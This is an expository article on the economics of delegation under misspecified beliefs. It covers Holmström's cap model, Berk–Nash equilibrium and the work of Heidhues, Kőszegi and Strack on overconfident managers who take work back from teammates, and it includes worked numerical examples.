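# Principals who misjudge their agent: the economics of delegation under misspecified beliefs

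## Delegation and what it means to misjudge an agent

A principal delegates when she hands a decision or task to an agent, who acts on her behalf. Chief executives delegate to middle managers, politicians to policy advisers, and a growing number of people to AI systems. The principal usually delegates because the agent knows something she does not, or because his time costs less than hers. Since she bears the consequences and the agent may want something different, she has to decide how much to leave to him.

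To delegate well, a principal needs an accurate view of her agent. Most of the economic theory of delegation assumes that she knows what he wants and how good he is at the work, and lacks only the information he holds. In a smaller literature, economists study principals whose view of the agent is misspecified, meaning that the truth is not among the possibilities they consider. These economists ask what such a principal delegates, how much her mistake harms her, and whether experience with the agent corrects it.

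### Holmström's delegation problem

The standard model comes from Bengt Holmström's *On The Theory of Delegation*, which he began in the late 1970s. Someone must choose a number d, such as a budget. The right number depends on circumstances, summarized by a state s that is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Only the agent sees s. The principal wants d to equal s, while the agent wants it to equal s + b, where b is his bias. For example, a manager who likes large budgets would spend b more than headquarters would, whatever the market conditions.

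Each party's loss is the square of the distance between the decision and that party's ideal, so the principal loses (d − s)² and the agent (d − s − b)². The principal cannot pay the agent to behave differently, but she can fix in advance the set of numbers from which he may choose. This set is his discretion. Ball and Gao (2023) note in *Benefiting from Bias* that she can use his information only by giving him discretion, which he will use to tilt the decision his way.

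If she sets no limits, he chooses s + b every time and she loses b². If she gives him no discretion, she has to pick one number for every state. The best one is 1/2, the average state, and her average loss is then 1/12, or about 0.083.

Between these lies the cap, a highest permitted number c. Spending limits, price caps, deficit ceilings and tariff bindings all work this way, as Jia (2026), in *Random Cap*, points out. Under a cap the agent takes s + b as long as that is below c, and takes c otherwise. The first case has probability c − b and costs the principal b². In the second she loses (c − s)². Averaging over all states gives her expected loss:

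L(c) = (c − b)b² + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3

The slope of this expression in c is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero at the best cap, c = 1 − b. In Ball and Gao's version of this condition, which is easier to remember and also covers many other distributions, the best cap is the number the principal would choose if she knew only that the cap was binding. Here the cap binds when s is between c − b and 1. The average of those states is (1 + c − b)/2, which equals c when c = 1 − b.

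The formula works for b up to 1/2. Beyond that, the cap would fall below b, the lowest number the agent ever wants, so he would choose the cap in every state and his information would go unused. The principal then does best to choose 1/2 herself. When b is below 1/2, a more biased agent gets less discretion. Writers on legislatures and the agencies they oversee call this the Ally Principle. Anesi and Seidmann (2011) confirm in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* that it holds in Holmström's model, though it can fail when the state takes only a few values.

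A cap is also the best rule of any kind in this model, but that depends on the setting. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, give conditions under which an unbroken range of permitted decisions remains optimal, and find that they hold when the two parties' preferences are close enough. Jia gives an exception in which the principal's ideal is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.9, and the agent always wants 0.1 more. If she permits only those two numbers, he picks the right one each time, which no cap can achieve.

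### The price of a wrong belief about bias

Now let the agent's bias be b while the principal believes that it is b'. She sets the cap at 1 − b'. Her actual loss follows from putting that cap into the expression above:

(1 − b' − b)b² + (b'³ + b³)/3

This holds for b' up to 1/2, and as long as b and b' add up to no more than 1, so that the agent does not sit at the cap in every state. Some values:

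| True bias | What the principal does | Her average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | believes 0, caps at 1 | 0.117 |
| 0.4 | decides alone, always 1/2 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | believes 0.4, caps at 0.6 | 0.075 |
| 0 | believes 0.4, caps at 0.6 | 0.021 |
| 0 | believes 0, caps at 1 | 0 |

When the agent's bias is 0.4, his information is worth little to the principal even if she sets the right cap, which leaves her less than 0.009 better off than deciding alone. Trusting him fully leaves her 0.034 worse off than deciding alone.

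The figure of 0.117 also depends on her setting a cap of 1. She has no particular reason to set one, because she expects him never to want more than that. With no limit at all, which Anesi and Seidmann call "full delegation", she loses b², or 0.16.

The opposite mistake, taking an unbiased agent to be biased, is milder. If the principal needlessly caps such an agent's decisions at 0.6, her loss is 0.021, compared with 0.083 if she decides alone. Adding a floor of 0.4 doubles her loss to 0.043, because it pushes the agent's low decisions up. If she were right about the bias, the floor would make no difference, since an agent with that bias never wants a decision below 0.4.

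Subtracting the loss under the correct cap leaves the extra loss from the wrong belief, which simplifies to (b − b')²(b' + 2b)/3. Small errors therefore add little loss. Mistaking a bias of 0.4 for 0.3, for example, adds about 0.004. Large errors add much more, and underestimating the bias is worse than overestimating it. Mistaking 0.4 for 0 adds exactly twice as much loss as mistaking 0 for 0.4. A principal who believes that her agent is unbiased does worse than if she decided alone once his true bias exceeds about 0.33.

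### Uncertain or misspecified

The principal's mistake about her agent would matter little if she soon discovered it. Whether she does depends on what she observes and which explanations she is willing to consider.

The principal starts with a prior, a set of weights on the possibilities before she sees any evidence. To update these weights by Bayes' rule, she multiplies each one by the probability of the evidence under that possibility, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Possibilities that made the evidence more likely gain weight relative to those that made it less likely.

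Take a principal who gives a weight of nine tenths to a bias of 0.1 and one tenth to a bias of 0.4. The truth is 0.4. She sees the agent's decisions but never the states, and for simplicity she keeps the cap at 0.9 throughout. A decision at the cap has probability 0.5 if the bias is 0.4, and 0.2 if it is 0.1, so each one multiplies the odds in favour of 0.4 by two and a half. The odds start at 1 to 9. After three decisions at the cap they stand at about 15.6 to 9, and the possibility she thought improbable now has a weight of 63 percent. Decisions between 0.4 and the cap are equally likely under both and change nothing. (Had the bias been 0.1, three decisions in ten would have fallen below 0.4 and settled the matter at once.)

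This principal was uncertain and badly wrong at first, but she considered the truth possible. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, state the general result that, under mild technical conditions, a Bayesian who considers the truth possible will eventually learn it if the data do not depend on her actions.

A second principal considers only two biases, 0 and 0.1. She gives the true bias, 0.4, a probability of zero, so no evidence can raise it. A decision at the cap has a probability of 0.2 if the bias is 0.1 and 0.1 if the bias is 0, so each one she sees favours 0.1, and she becomes more and more certain of it. She then expects a fifth of decisions to land on the cap. Half of them do, which she can explain only as a long run of high states. With the cap at 0.9, her average loss is 0.102, so she would still do better to decide alone, and observing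 more decisions will not reduce that loss.

The principal's subjective model, meaning the possibilities she considers and what each predicts, is misspecified. She still learns within it, and her belief still settles on the possibility that fits the data best. The theory of Berk–Nash equilibrium makes this precise by measuring fit with the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

A principal who sees half the decisions hit the cap might well start to doubt their view of the agent. Esponda and Pouzo acknowledge that the models they review assume the evidence never leads people to question their own model. They find this assumption natural for a bias that people do not recognise in themselves, such as overconfidence, but less so for people who knowingly simplify. The numerical example is an extreme case because the misfit is so plain. A wrong view is more likely to last where its predictions are nearly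 right.

A principal who knows that she does not know the agent's bias can plan for that. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule for a principal who knows only an upper limit on the bias. The rule's guarantee depends on that limit being correct, so it does not protect a principal who is sure that the bias is at most 0.1 when it is 0.4.

A decision maker may fail to learn the truth even when her beliefs leave room for it. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, study this problem when her own choices generate the data. For example, an advertiser may want to know both what she would sell without advertising and how much each unit of advertising adds. She can separate the two only if her spending varies. But as her estimates settle, so does her spending, and the sales figures then fit a strong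 advertising effect with low base sales about as well as a weak effect with high base sales. Kaji and colleagues prove that for a broad class of decision rules, including maximising expected profit period by period, she fails to learn the truth with probability one.

Holmström's model has a cruder form of the same problem. A principal who is pessimistic enough to decide alone learns nothing about her agent's bias, because he must choose 1/2 whatever his bias is. She could learn about it by loosening the rule for a while and watching what he does. But a principal who has ruled out the truth would just fit the wrong model to the data from that experiment.

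### Preferences, information and ability

The examples so far concern the agent's preferences. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which people misjudged the preferences of an AI chatbot. When asked what the chatbot would choose on a user's behalf, participants gave answers much closer to what people choose than to what the chatbot chose. A principal can also misjudge what her agent knows or can do, even when she is right about what he wants.

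The first thing a principal can misjudge is what her agent knows. In Holmström's model, the agent observes the state without effort. If he shares the principal's aims but cannot in fact observe the state, he will choose 1/2, as she would have done, and she loses 0.083 when she expected to lose nothing. In Ball and Gao's model, the agent must make an effort he would rather avoid to learn the state, and he may still fail. When his bias is small, the best rule forbids the decisions around the one he would choose if he learned nothing, which makes staying ignorant unattractive. A principal who assumes he already knows the state would see no reason to forbid those decisions, so she would allow them, and he would put less effort into learning the state. A more knowledgeable agent is not always better for her, however. Anesi and Seidmann find that, for an intermediate range of biases, she does better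 with an agent who cannot tell certain states apart than with a full expert who has the same bias.

Ability is a separate matter, since Holmström's agent always hits the number he aims at. Suppose instead that he is unbiased and faces no limits, but misses by a random error with mean zero and variance v. The principal's average loss is then v, so she gains from delegating only if v is below 1/12, which corresponds to a standard deviation below about 0.29.

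If v is 0.16, a principal who sets no restrictions loses as much on average with him as with an accurate agent whose bias is 0.4. If she sees only that average, she cannot tell which agent she has. She could tell if she saw the individual errors, because the biased agent always errs upward by 0.4. Otherwise, her conclusion depends on what she was sure of beforehand. A principal who is certain that a biased agent shares her aims will decide that he is careless and look for a more careful one, when she needs a lower cap.

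Most economic research on contracts under mistaken beliefs puts the mistake on the agent's side. Kőszegi writes in *Behavioral Contract Theory* that almost all applications combine a psychologically realistic agent with a fully rational principal. In *Equilibrium contracts and boundedly rational expectations*, for example, Schumacher and Thysen (2022) describe a marketer who overlooks the harm that cold calls do to the firm's reputation and overestimates how far sales would drop without them. The marketer therefore makes the calls for weaker incentives than a better-informed colleague would need. The principal gains from this error, but Li and Oikonomou (2024) show in *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs* that even a slight misspecification in the agent's beliefs can cut the principal's revenue sharply.

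When the mistake is the principal's own, we need to establish what she misjudges, what she observes, what she concludes from it, and whether more data would help. The principal who considered only biases of 0 and 0.1 misjudged her agent's preferences. She observed his decisions but not the states behind them. She concluded that his bias was 0.1 and that the states had been running high, and more data made her more confident in these conclusions.

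## Berk–Nash equilibrium: where beliefs settle when the truth is ruled out

The principal who considered only biases of 0 and 0.1 became more and more certain of 0.1, the less wrong of the two. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that this generally happens to a Bayesian whose model excludes the truth. After a long series of independent observations, she places nearly all the weight of her belief on the possibilities that fit the data best.

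### Measuring the fit

Statisticians measure misfit with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each outcome y, let p(y) be its true probability and q(y) its probability under the possibility in question. Then

KL = Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/q(y)]

where the sum runs over all outcomes. The divergence is zero if q matches p exactly, and positive otherwise.

This measure determines where Bayes' rule leads in the long run. Over many observations, the odds in favour of the better-fitting of two possibilities grow exponentially, at a rate equal to the difference between their divergences, so even a small difference in fit eventually decides between them. In the example with the cap at 0.9, the divergence is 0.46 for a bias of 0.1 and 0.80 for a bias of 0, so the principal soon rejects 0.

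Esponda and Pouzo, in their 2026 chapter, illustrate the theorem with a fair coin. Someone tosses it repeatedly but considers only 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 as possible chances of heads. The divergences of these values from the true 0.5 are 0.14, 0.09, 0.02 and 0.51, so she comes to believe in 0.6, which has the smallest. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the odds of 0.6 over 0.3 have grown almost 800-fold.

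The best-fitting possibility is not always the one numerically closest to the truth. If the true chance of heads is 0.9, then 0.75 fits better than 0.99, because tails come up ten times as often as they would if the chance of heads were 0.99. A possibility that gives zero probability to an event that does happen has infinite divergence, and one observation of that event eliminates it.

Possibilities can also tie for the best fit, as 0.25 and 0.75 do if the person tossing the fair coin considers only those two. Her belief then never settles. Each head triples the odds in favour of 0.75 and each tail divides them by three, so the odds depend only on how far heads are ahead of tails. That lead drifts up and down without limit and keeps returning to zero. A lead of ten either way is quite normal after 100 tosses, and if she started with even odds, she now favours one value by about 59,000 to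 1. Most of the time she is almost certain of one wrong answer or the other, and every so often she changes her mind completely. Berk had already shown with an example that beliefs need not converge when there are ties.

### When the principal's own choices shape the data

The person in Berk's theorem only watches, but a principal also acts, and her actions affect what she sees. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) extends the theorem to this case. One of its examples, based on a story from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, concerns an instructor who watches a student perform, praises or criticises him, and then watches him perform again.

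The student's performances are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so the feedback has no effect. After a very good performance the next one is usually worse, and after a very bad one it is usually better, because most performances are closer to the average. The instructor does not allow for this regression to the mean. She believes the second performance equals the first plus the effect of her feedback and some noise, and she estimates the effects of praise and criticism from experience. She wants the second performance to be good, but insincere feedback damages her reputation. In this example, when she criticises an above-average performance, she loses 2 points for every point by which it exceeded the average.

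Suppose she starts by praising every performance above the average and criticising every one below it. The performances she praises average 0.8 and the ones that follow average 0, so she concludes that praise lowers performance by 0.8 and, by the same reasoning, that criticism raises it by 0.8. Criticism now seems worth 1.6 points more than praise, so she begins to criticise performances up to 0.8 above the average.

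This changes her data. She now praises only performances above 0.8, which are followed by larger drops, so praise looks even more harmful than before. Her threshold rises to 0.87 and then settles at 0.88. There she criticises 81 percent of all performances, and believes that criticism adds 0.3 points and praise takes away 1.4.

At this threshold, her feedback is the best she can give if her estimates are right, and her estimates are the ones that best fit the results of that feedback. Esponda and Pouzo call such a state a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Economists had asked since the 1970s when people with a wrong theory would stop revising it, but Esponda and Pouzo note in their later chapter that the early work made no systematic connection to Berk's theorem.

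To state the definition formally, let Q(y|a) be the true probability of outcome y after action a, and let Qₘ(y|a) be its probability under possibility m. K(m, a) is the KL divergence between these two distributions. If the principal takes action a in a share σ(a) of all periods, the overall misfit of possibility m is the weighted average

K(m, σ) = Σ σ(a) K(m, a)

The shares σ are a Berk–Nash equilibrium if there is a belief about m for which two conditions hold:

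- Optimality: every action with a positive share gives the highest expected payoff under that belief.
- Best fit: the belief puts weight only on possibilities with the smallest K(m, σ).

An action the principal never takes has no weight in the average, so the best-fit condition does not restrict her beliefs about it beyond what her model already rules out. Esponda and Pouzo prove that, under mild conditions, every game with finitely many actions and outcomes has at least one Berk–Nash equilibrium, though she may have to alternate between actions.

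### Nash and self-confirming equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium has the same optimality condition but requires correct beliefs. A self-confirming equilibrium, which game theorists developed in the late 1980s and early 1990s, is less strict. People must be right about the consequences of what they do, but can be wrong about what would happen if they did something else. For example, the pessimistic principal who decides everything herself is right about the results of deciding alone but wrong about her agent. The instructor is in a worse position, because she sees the results of both praise and criticism every day and is wrong about both.

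Esponda and Pouzo show that if a principal's model contains the truth, any Berk–Nash equilibrium is also self-confirming. It is a Nash equilibrium as well if the data leave her with only one account of what each action would do, including those she does not take.

A model that looks wrong can meet both requirements. In another of their examples, a government that cares about both inflation and unemployment chooses the inflation rate. Unemployment falls only when inflation is higher than the public expected, but the government thinks that inflation itself lowers unemployment. As long as the public's forecast stays the same, the government overestimates unemployment at zero inflation by just enough to make up for the forecast it has left out, and it correctly estimates how much a little more inflation would reduce unemployment. Its model therefore fits the data perfectly, and it chooses the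 same policy as a government that understood the role of surprise.

### An agent's bias read as a fact about the world

A principal's beliefs can also fit her data perfectly and still contain a mistake that increases her loss. In an invented example, a principal faces many similar decisions, such as setting budgets for the branches of a company. Each branch's right budget s is drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean θ that she does not know. For some branches she leaves the decision to an agent, who observes s and chooses s + b plus a random error with mean zero and variance 1. For the others she sets the budget herself without seeing s, so her best choice is her estimate of θ. As before, her loss is the squared distance between the budget and s.

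The principal is certain that b is 0. She sees the agent's decisions, but neither the right budgets nor her losses.

The agent's decisions follow a normal distribution with mean θ + b and variance 2. If the principal believes that the average right budget is m, she expects his decisions to have mean m and variance 2. The divergence between these two distributions is

K(m) = (θ + b − m)²/4

which is zero at m = θ + b. Her best-fitting belief is therefore that the average right budget is θ + b, and this is also what she chooses when she decides for herself. Both conditions for a Berk–Nash equilibrium hold. She has taken the agent's bias for a fact about the branches.

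She has no reason to suspect her mistake, because the average, spread and shape of the agent's decisions are all exactly as she expects. No statistical test on those decisions could reveal it. By contrast, the principal who expected a fifth of decisions at the cap and saw half could have noticed that something was wrong.

Experience can even make her belief worse. Let θ be 10 and b be 2, and suppose she starts with the correct estimate of 10 and a variance of 1. After n decisions, Bayes' rule gives their average a weight of n/(n + 2) and her initial estimate the rest. On average, her estimate is 11.6 after 8 decisions and 11.96 after 98. By then the standard deviation of her belief is 0.14, so she considers the true value almost impossible.

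She expects an average loss of 1 per branch, whether she delegates or not. When she delegates, she actually loses 5, of which 4 comes from the bias and 1 from the agent's random errors. When she decides for herself, she chooses 12 and again loses 5. If she knew about the bias, she could subtract 2 from the average of his decisions, choose 10, and lose only 1. Deciding for herself does not help as long as she relies on what she learned from the agent.

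Suppose an unbiased colleague handles some of the agent's branches. If the biased agent makes a share q of the decisions, the principal's best-fitting estimate is θ + qb, which is 11 if each of them makes half. How she divides the work therefore determines what she believes about the branches, even though she thinks the two agents are interchangeable and the division is irrelevant. She could now notice her mistake, because the two agents' averages differ by 2, which she can explain only as random variation. The divergence is now 0.25 instead of zero.

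Esponda and Pouzo's main framework assumes that people observe their own payoffs, but the principal in this example does not. If she did, she would notice that her losses averaged 5 instead of 1. In an appendix, Esponda and Pouzo extend the definition to people who see only part of what determines their payoffs. They point out that a belief about what someone observes may then be consistent with several accounts of what she does not observe, and so with different expected payoffs. Decisions that average 12 are consistent with any mean and bias that add up to 12, such as a mean of 10 and a bias of 2, or a mean of 12 and no bias.

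For this reason, an open mind would help the principal only partly. Suppose she considers any bias possible, expects it to be around 0, and is as unsure about it as about the mean. After many decisions she knows that the two add up to 12, which is 2 more than she expected. She attributes half of the difference to each, so she believes that the mean is 11 and the bias is 1. More decisions of the same kind will not bring her closer to the truth.

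### Which equilibria can last

In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the principal has no reason to change her actions or beliefs, but she will not necessarily reach one.

Esponda and Pouzo's main result is that if a principal's behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Suppose that from some point on she always takes action a. Her observations then all come from the same distribution, and by Berk's theorem her belief concentrates on the possibilities that fit it best. Since she keeps choosing a, it must be optimal under such a belief. Esponda and Pouzo's original proof assumes that her payoffs also vary slightly at random. *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021) drops this assumption and also covers people who plan ahead. They may experiment for a while, but their actions settle only once they see no more value in experimenting.

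Some equilibria, however, cannot last. Fudenberg and colleagues show that an action can be a long-run outcome only if, roughly, it is optimal whichever of the tied best-fitting possibilities the person comes to believe.

In their example, a seller can charge 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7. Customers' willingness to pay is spread evenly between 3 and 7, but she thinks it is spread evenly either between 0 and 8 or between 2 and 10. At a price of 5, half of the customers buy. She would expect 37.5 percent to buy under the low range and 62.5 percent under the high range, so the two fit equally well. A price of 5 is the best choice if the high range is right, so it is a Berk–Nash equilibrium, and the only one.

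But the seller will not stay at 5. Her belief drifts as in the coin example, and eventually a run of refusals convinces her of the low range, for which the best price is 4. At 4, three quarters of the customers buy, exactly as she would expect under the high range, so she eventually goes back to 5 and the cycle repeats.

An equilibrium is much more secure if its action is strictly better than all others under every best-fitting belief. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that these are exactly the equilibria a person is very likely to end up in if she starts close enough to them. There may be more than one such equilibrium. In another of their examples, a seller chooses an output of 1 or 2, and a competitor then chooses between the same two outputs. He produces 2 with probability two thirds if she has chosen 1, and one third if she has chosen 2. She does not realise that his choice depends on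 hers. Her profit is her own output multiplied by the difference between 4.5 and total output.

She earns 2.33 on average with high output and 1.83 with low output. But while she produces little, she sees that her competitor usually produces a lot. She assumes he would do so whatever she produced, so she expects to earn only 1.67 with high output and keeps producing little. If she produces a lot, what she sees likewise leads her to keep doing so. Whatever her starting belief within this model, she has some chance of settling on either output, depending on what the competitor happens to do early on. A principal could make a similar mistake about an agent who works harder under close supervision, if she thinks his diligence is a fixed trait.

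Such an equilibrium may also be unreachable from some starting beliefs. Fudenberg and colleagues describe a central bank that would do best to peg its currency to the dollar and would keep the peg once it had tried it. If the bank starts out nearly certain that a peg would provoke a speculative attack, it lets the currency float and never learns how likely a peg was to provoke one.

### Behaviour that never settles

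In some cases, no single action is an equilibrium. The standard example goes back to a 1991 paper by Yaw Nyarko, and Esponda and Pouzo use it in both of their papers. A monopolist can charge either 2 or 10. She sells 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high price, so the low price brings in more revenue. She believes that sales equal α − β × price plus noise, with α between 33 and 40 and β between 3 and 3.5. Only α = 42 and β = 4 match both sales figures, and she has ruled those values out. The table shows the revenue she expects from each price, depending on which price she has been charging.

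| What she charges | Best-fitting demand | Expected revenue at 2 | Expected revenue at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | α = 40, β = 3 | 68 | 100 |
| Always 10 | β from 3.1 to 3.5, α = 2 + 10β | 54 to 60 | 20 |
| 10 in one period out of 36, otherwise 2 | α = 40, β = 3.33 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| True demand | α = 42, β = 4 | 68 | 20 |

If she always charges 2, she underestimates how much a higher price would reduce her sales, so 10 looks better. Once she charges 10, she sells very little, and 2 looks better. She is indifferent between the two prices only if she charges 10 in exactly one period out of 36, which is the only Berk–Nash equilibrium. The high price must be this rare because each sales figure at that price changes her estimate of β a lot.

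The monopolist never deliberately mixes the two prices in these proportions. She charges whichever price seems better in each period and keeps switching, but the share of periods in which she charges 10 converges to 1/36. The proof uses a method from *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019), which tracks the share of periods in which a person takes each action instead of the actions themselves. When the share of high prices is below 1/36, her estimates make 10 look better and the share rises. When it is above 1/36, they make the lower price look better and the share falls.

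At this point she expects to earn 66.7 per period, and she does. She sells slightly more than she expects at the low price and much less at the high price, but the differences in revenue cancel out on average. Someone who looked only at her total revenue would see nothing wrong with her beliefs. But she would earn 68 if she always charged 2.

Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) prove that beliefs converge rather than cycle in a class of problems where both the initial belief and the noise are normally distributed. But convergence does not guarantee that a small error in the model leads to only a small error in beliefs.

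In their 2026 chapter, Esponda and Pouzo describe an example by Frick, Iijima and Ishii in which someone wants to find out whether her ability is low or high. Each period she chooses how much effort to put into a test. Her chance of success is a base rate plus her effort multiplied by her ability, and she slightly underestimates the base rate. As she becomes surer of her ability she puts in less effort, so her results depend less on ability and more on the base rate. She succeeds a little more often than she expected and attributes the difference to her ability.

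Suppose the base rate is 0.31 but she thinks it is 0.30, and her ability is 0.3 but she thinks it could be either 0.3 or 0.5. With an effort of 0.02, she succeeds with probability 0.316. She would expect 0.306 if her ability were low and 0.310 if it were high. High ability fits better, so she ends up convinced that her ability is high. Frick and colleagues show that this happens however small her mistake about the base rate is.

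### What the concept takes as given

Some assumptions behind Berk–Nash equilibrium are easy to relax. For instance, the definition in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* allows decision rules other than choosing the best action given one's beliefs. The subjective model is harder to do without. Economists who use the concept have to specify what the principal considers possible, and the theory does not explain why she considers only those possibilities.

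The details of that model can matter a great deal. Esponda and Pouzo compare two taxpayers who choose how hard to work under a progressive tax. Neither realises that the marginal rate, the rate on an extra unit of income, rises with income. One thinks that tax is a fixed percentage of income. His estimate of that percentage settles at his average rate, which is lower than his marginal rate, so he works too much. The other thinks that tax is a fixed amount plus a fixed percentage of income. If his income is normally distributed around its expected level, his estimate of the percentage settles at the true expected marginal rate, and he works exactly as much as he should. Knowing only that people ignore the progressive rates is therefore not enough to predict whether they will work too much.

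Esponda and Pouzo object to assuming the mistaken belief directly, for instance that the instructor thinks criticism works and praise does harm. They argue that this could mislead anyone who applied the assumption to a different situation. The instructor's belief comes from ignoring regression to the mean, and its strength depends on which performances she praises. If she had to give praise and criticism at random, she would see no difference between them on average, and the same model would lead her to conclude that neither had any effect.

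In the branch example, the principal's conclusion about the agent's bias depends on what she takes for granted. Suppose she considered any bias possible but was certain that the average right budget was 10. From the same decisions, which average 12, she would correctly conclude that the agent had a bias of 2. If she were certain that the right average was 9, she would conclude that his bias was 3. Both conclusions fit the decisions perfectly, so an economist who wants to predict her belief has to find out what she was sure of before she saw any data.

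## A manager who overrates herself and takes work back

People are often too sure of their own ability. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, study a manager who overrates her ability and never revises that opinion. When results disappoint her, she looks for the cause elsewhere. If she shares the work with a teammate, she decides that he is less able than she thought and takes some of his work back. He should have kept that work, so results get worse, and she thinks even less of him.

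### What she gets and what she expects

In each period the manager takes an action e and produces output Q(e, a, φ) plus random noise. Her ability is a, and φ is what Heidhues and colleagues call the fundamental, a fixed feature of her situation that she cannot observe directly, such as a teammate's ability or an employee's motivation. Output rises with a and φ, and the best action is higher when φ is higher.

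The true values are A and Φ. The manager is certain that her ability is ã, which is higher than A. She starts with a correct prior about the fundamental, updates it by Bayes' rule, and in each period takes the action from which she expects the most output. If she believes that the fundamental is φ, she takes the action e*(φ), and her average surprise is

Γ(φ) = Q(e*(φ), A, Φ) − Q(e*(φ), ã, φ)

The first term is the output she gets on average and the second is the output she expects. A negative surprise makes her more pessimistic about the fundamental, and a positive one makes her more optimistic. At a stable belief the surprise is zero, and the belief and the action she bases on it form a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

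Heidhues and colleagues assume that she never revises her opinion of herself, both because this keeps the model simple and because psychologists have found that people are very reluctant to think less of themselves. They also analyse a version in which she is unsure of her ability at first but overestimates her contribution to the results. (When researchers ask married couples how much of the housework each does, the answers typically add up to more than 100 percent.) Experience then makes her just as overconfident, and she ends up with the same mistaken belief about the fundamental.

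### Taking work back, step by step

In their first application, e is the share of a job that the manager delegates. To see what can happen, let output be

a(1 − e²) + φ(2e − e²)

If the manager does everything herself, output is a, and if she delegates everything, it is φ. Sharing the work produces more than either, because she and the agent each get less done per hour as their load grows. The best share to delegate is φ/(a + φ). When both true abilities are 1, she should delegate half the job, which gives an output of 1.5.

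Now suppose she thinks her own ability is 1.2. She starts with the correct belief that her teammate's is 1, so she delegates 0.455 of the job and expects an output of 1.655, but gets 1.496. Since she is sure of her own contribution, she can explain the shortfall only by lowering her estimate of his ability to 0.774. The table shows what happens next if she keeps each share long enough to learn its average output and then judges him by that average alone.

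| Stage | Her belief about his ability | Share she delegates | Output she expects | Output she gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.455 | 1.655 | 1.496 |
| 2 | 0.774 | 0.392 | 1.504 | 1.477 |
| 3 | 0.732 | 0.379 | 1.477 | 1.471 |
| In the end | 0.717 | 0.374 | 1.468 | 1.468 |

If she could not have changed the share, her belief would have stopped at 0.774. It falls further because she acts on it. Each time she takes work back, she expects output to improve a little, but it drops and she blames her teammate. Heidhues and colleagues call this self-defeating learning. They prove that a manager who starts at or near the best action ends up with a worse belief and lower output if she can respond to what she learns than if she cannot.

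Their proof requires that the best action either hardly depends on her own ability or moves in opposite directions as her ability and the fundamental rise. Delegation meets the second condition because a more able manager should delegate less, while a manager with a more able teammate should delegate more. Overrating herself and underrating him therefore both lead her to keep too much of the work. Heidhues and colleagues see a similar dynamic in the "set-up-to-fail syndrome" described by the management researchers Jean-François Manzoni and Jean-Louis Barsoux, in which a manager reacts to a subordinate's poor performance with closer control and duller tasks, which discourage him and worsen his performance.

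In the example she loses only about 2 percent of output. But if she thinks her ability is 1.3, no positive estimate of her teammate's ability matches her results. In successive stages her estimate falls from 1 to 0.64, 0.52, 0.43, 0.36, 0.26 and 0.04, and then she stops delegating. Output is now 1, a third less than it could be. She still expects 1.3, but she can no longer blame the shortfall on her teammate, who isn't doing any of the work.

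The tipping point is a self-assessment of about 1.27. Below it, there are two steady-state beliefs about the teammate, and learning moves the manager away from the lower one. A manager who rates her own ability at 1.2 therefore also stops delegating if her initial opinion of her teammate is below about 0.18.

The paper's main convergence theorem does not cover this collapse. Heidhues and colleagues prove that the manager's belief converges to the stable belief with probability one if there is exactly one stable belief and the fundamental's effect on output never falls below some minimum. The example meets neither condition, because the teammate's effect on output shrinks to nothing as his share does, and there are either two stable beliefs or none. The theorem's proof works by elimination. The values of the fundamental that the manager eventually rules out limit her actions, and those limits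 let her rule out more values, until only one is left.

Supervision can create a similar spiral. In another of their applications, an employee does some work his manager can easily monitor, such as writing reports, and some she cannot, such as helping colleagues. When she demands more reports, he helps less. If she overrates the organisation she runs, she takes disappointing results as a sign that he lacks motivation and demands more reports. Heidhues and colleagues compare this to the vicious circles sociologists have described, in which management responds to disappointing performance with more monitoring, alienates the employees, and then tightens control further.

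### Higher stakes and larger errors

One might expect a manager to get closer to the right decision when mistakes cost her more. Heidhues and colleagues find the opposite, and a second version of their model makes it easy to see why. Output is now

Q = a + φ − L(e − φ)

so the best action is equal to the fundamental, and L is the loss from missing it. For example, φ could be an employee's motivation and e the freedom his manager gives him. Let the loss be k times the distance between the two, with k between 0 and 1, and set the true values of a and φ to zero.

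A manager who overrates herself by Δ and believes that the fundamental is φ chooses e = φ. She expects an output of Δ + φ and gets −k|φ|. The two are equal when

φ = −Δ/(1 − k)

If her action is fixed at the correct value of zero, she gets an output of 0 and expects Δ + φ − k|φ|, so her belief settles at −Δ/(1 + k), which is closer to the truth. She then attributes part of her disappointing results to the action, which she thinks does not suit the employee. When she is free to choose, she thinks her action suits him perfectly, so she explains the loss it causes by thinking even less of him.

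A manager who underrates herself by Δ makes the opposite error. Her belief about the fundamental is too high by Δ/(1 − k) if her action is fixed, but by only Δ/(1 + k) if she can adjust it. The table shows the size of the error in each case when Δ is 1.

| Cost of a mismatch, k | Overconfident, action fixed | Overconfident, free to adjust | Underconfident, action fixed | Underconfident, free to adjust |
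|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 5 | 5 | 0.56 |

An underconfident manager does better than she expected and concludes that her employee is highly motivated. She then gives him too much freedom, and the disappointing results move her belief about him back towards the truth, which limits her error. An overconfident manager is disappointed from the start, and when she responds by taking work back, the results disappoint her further.

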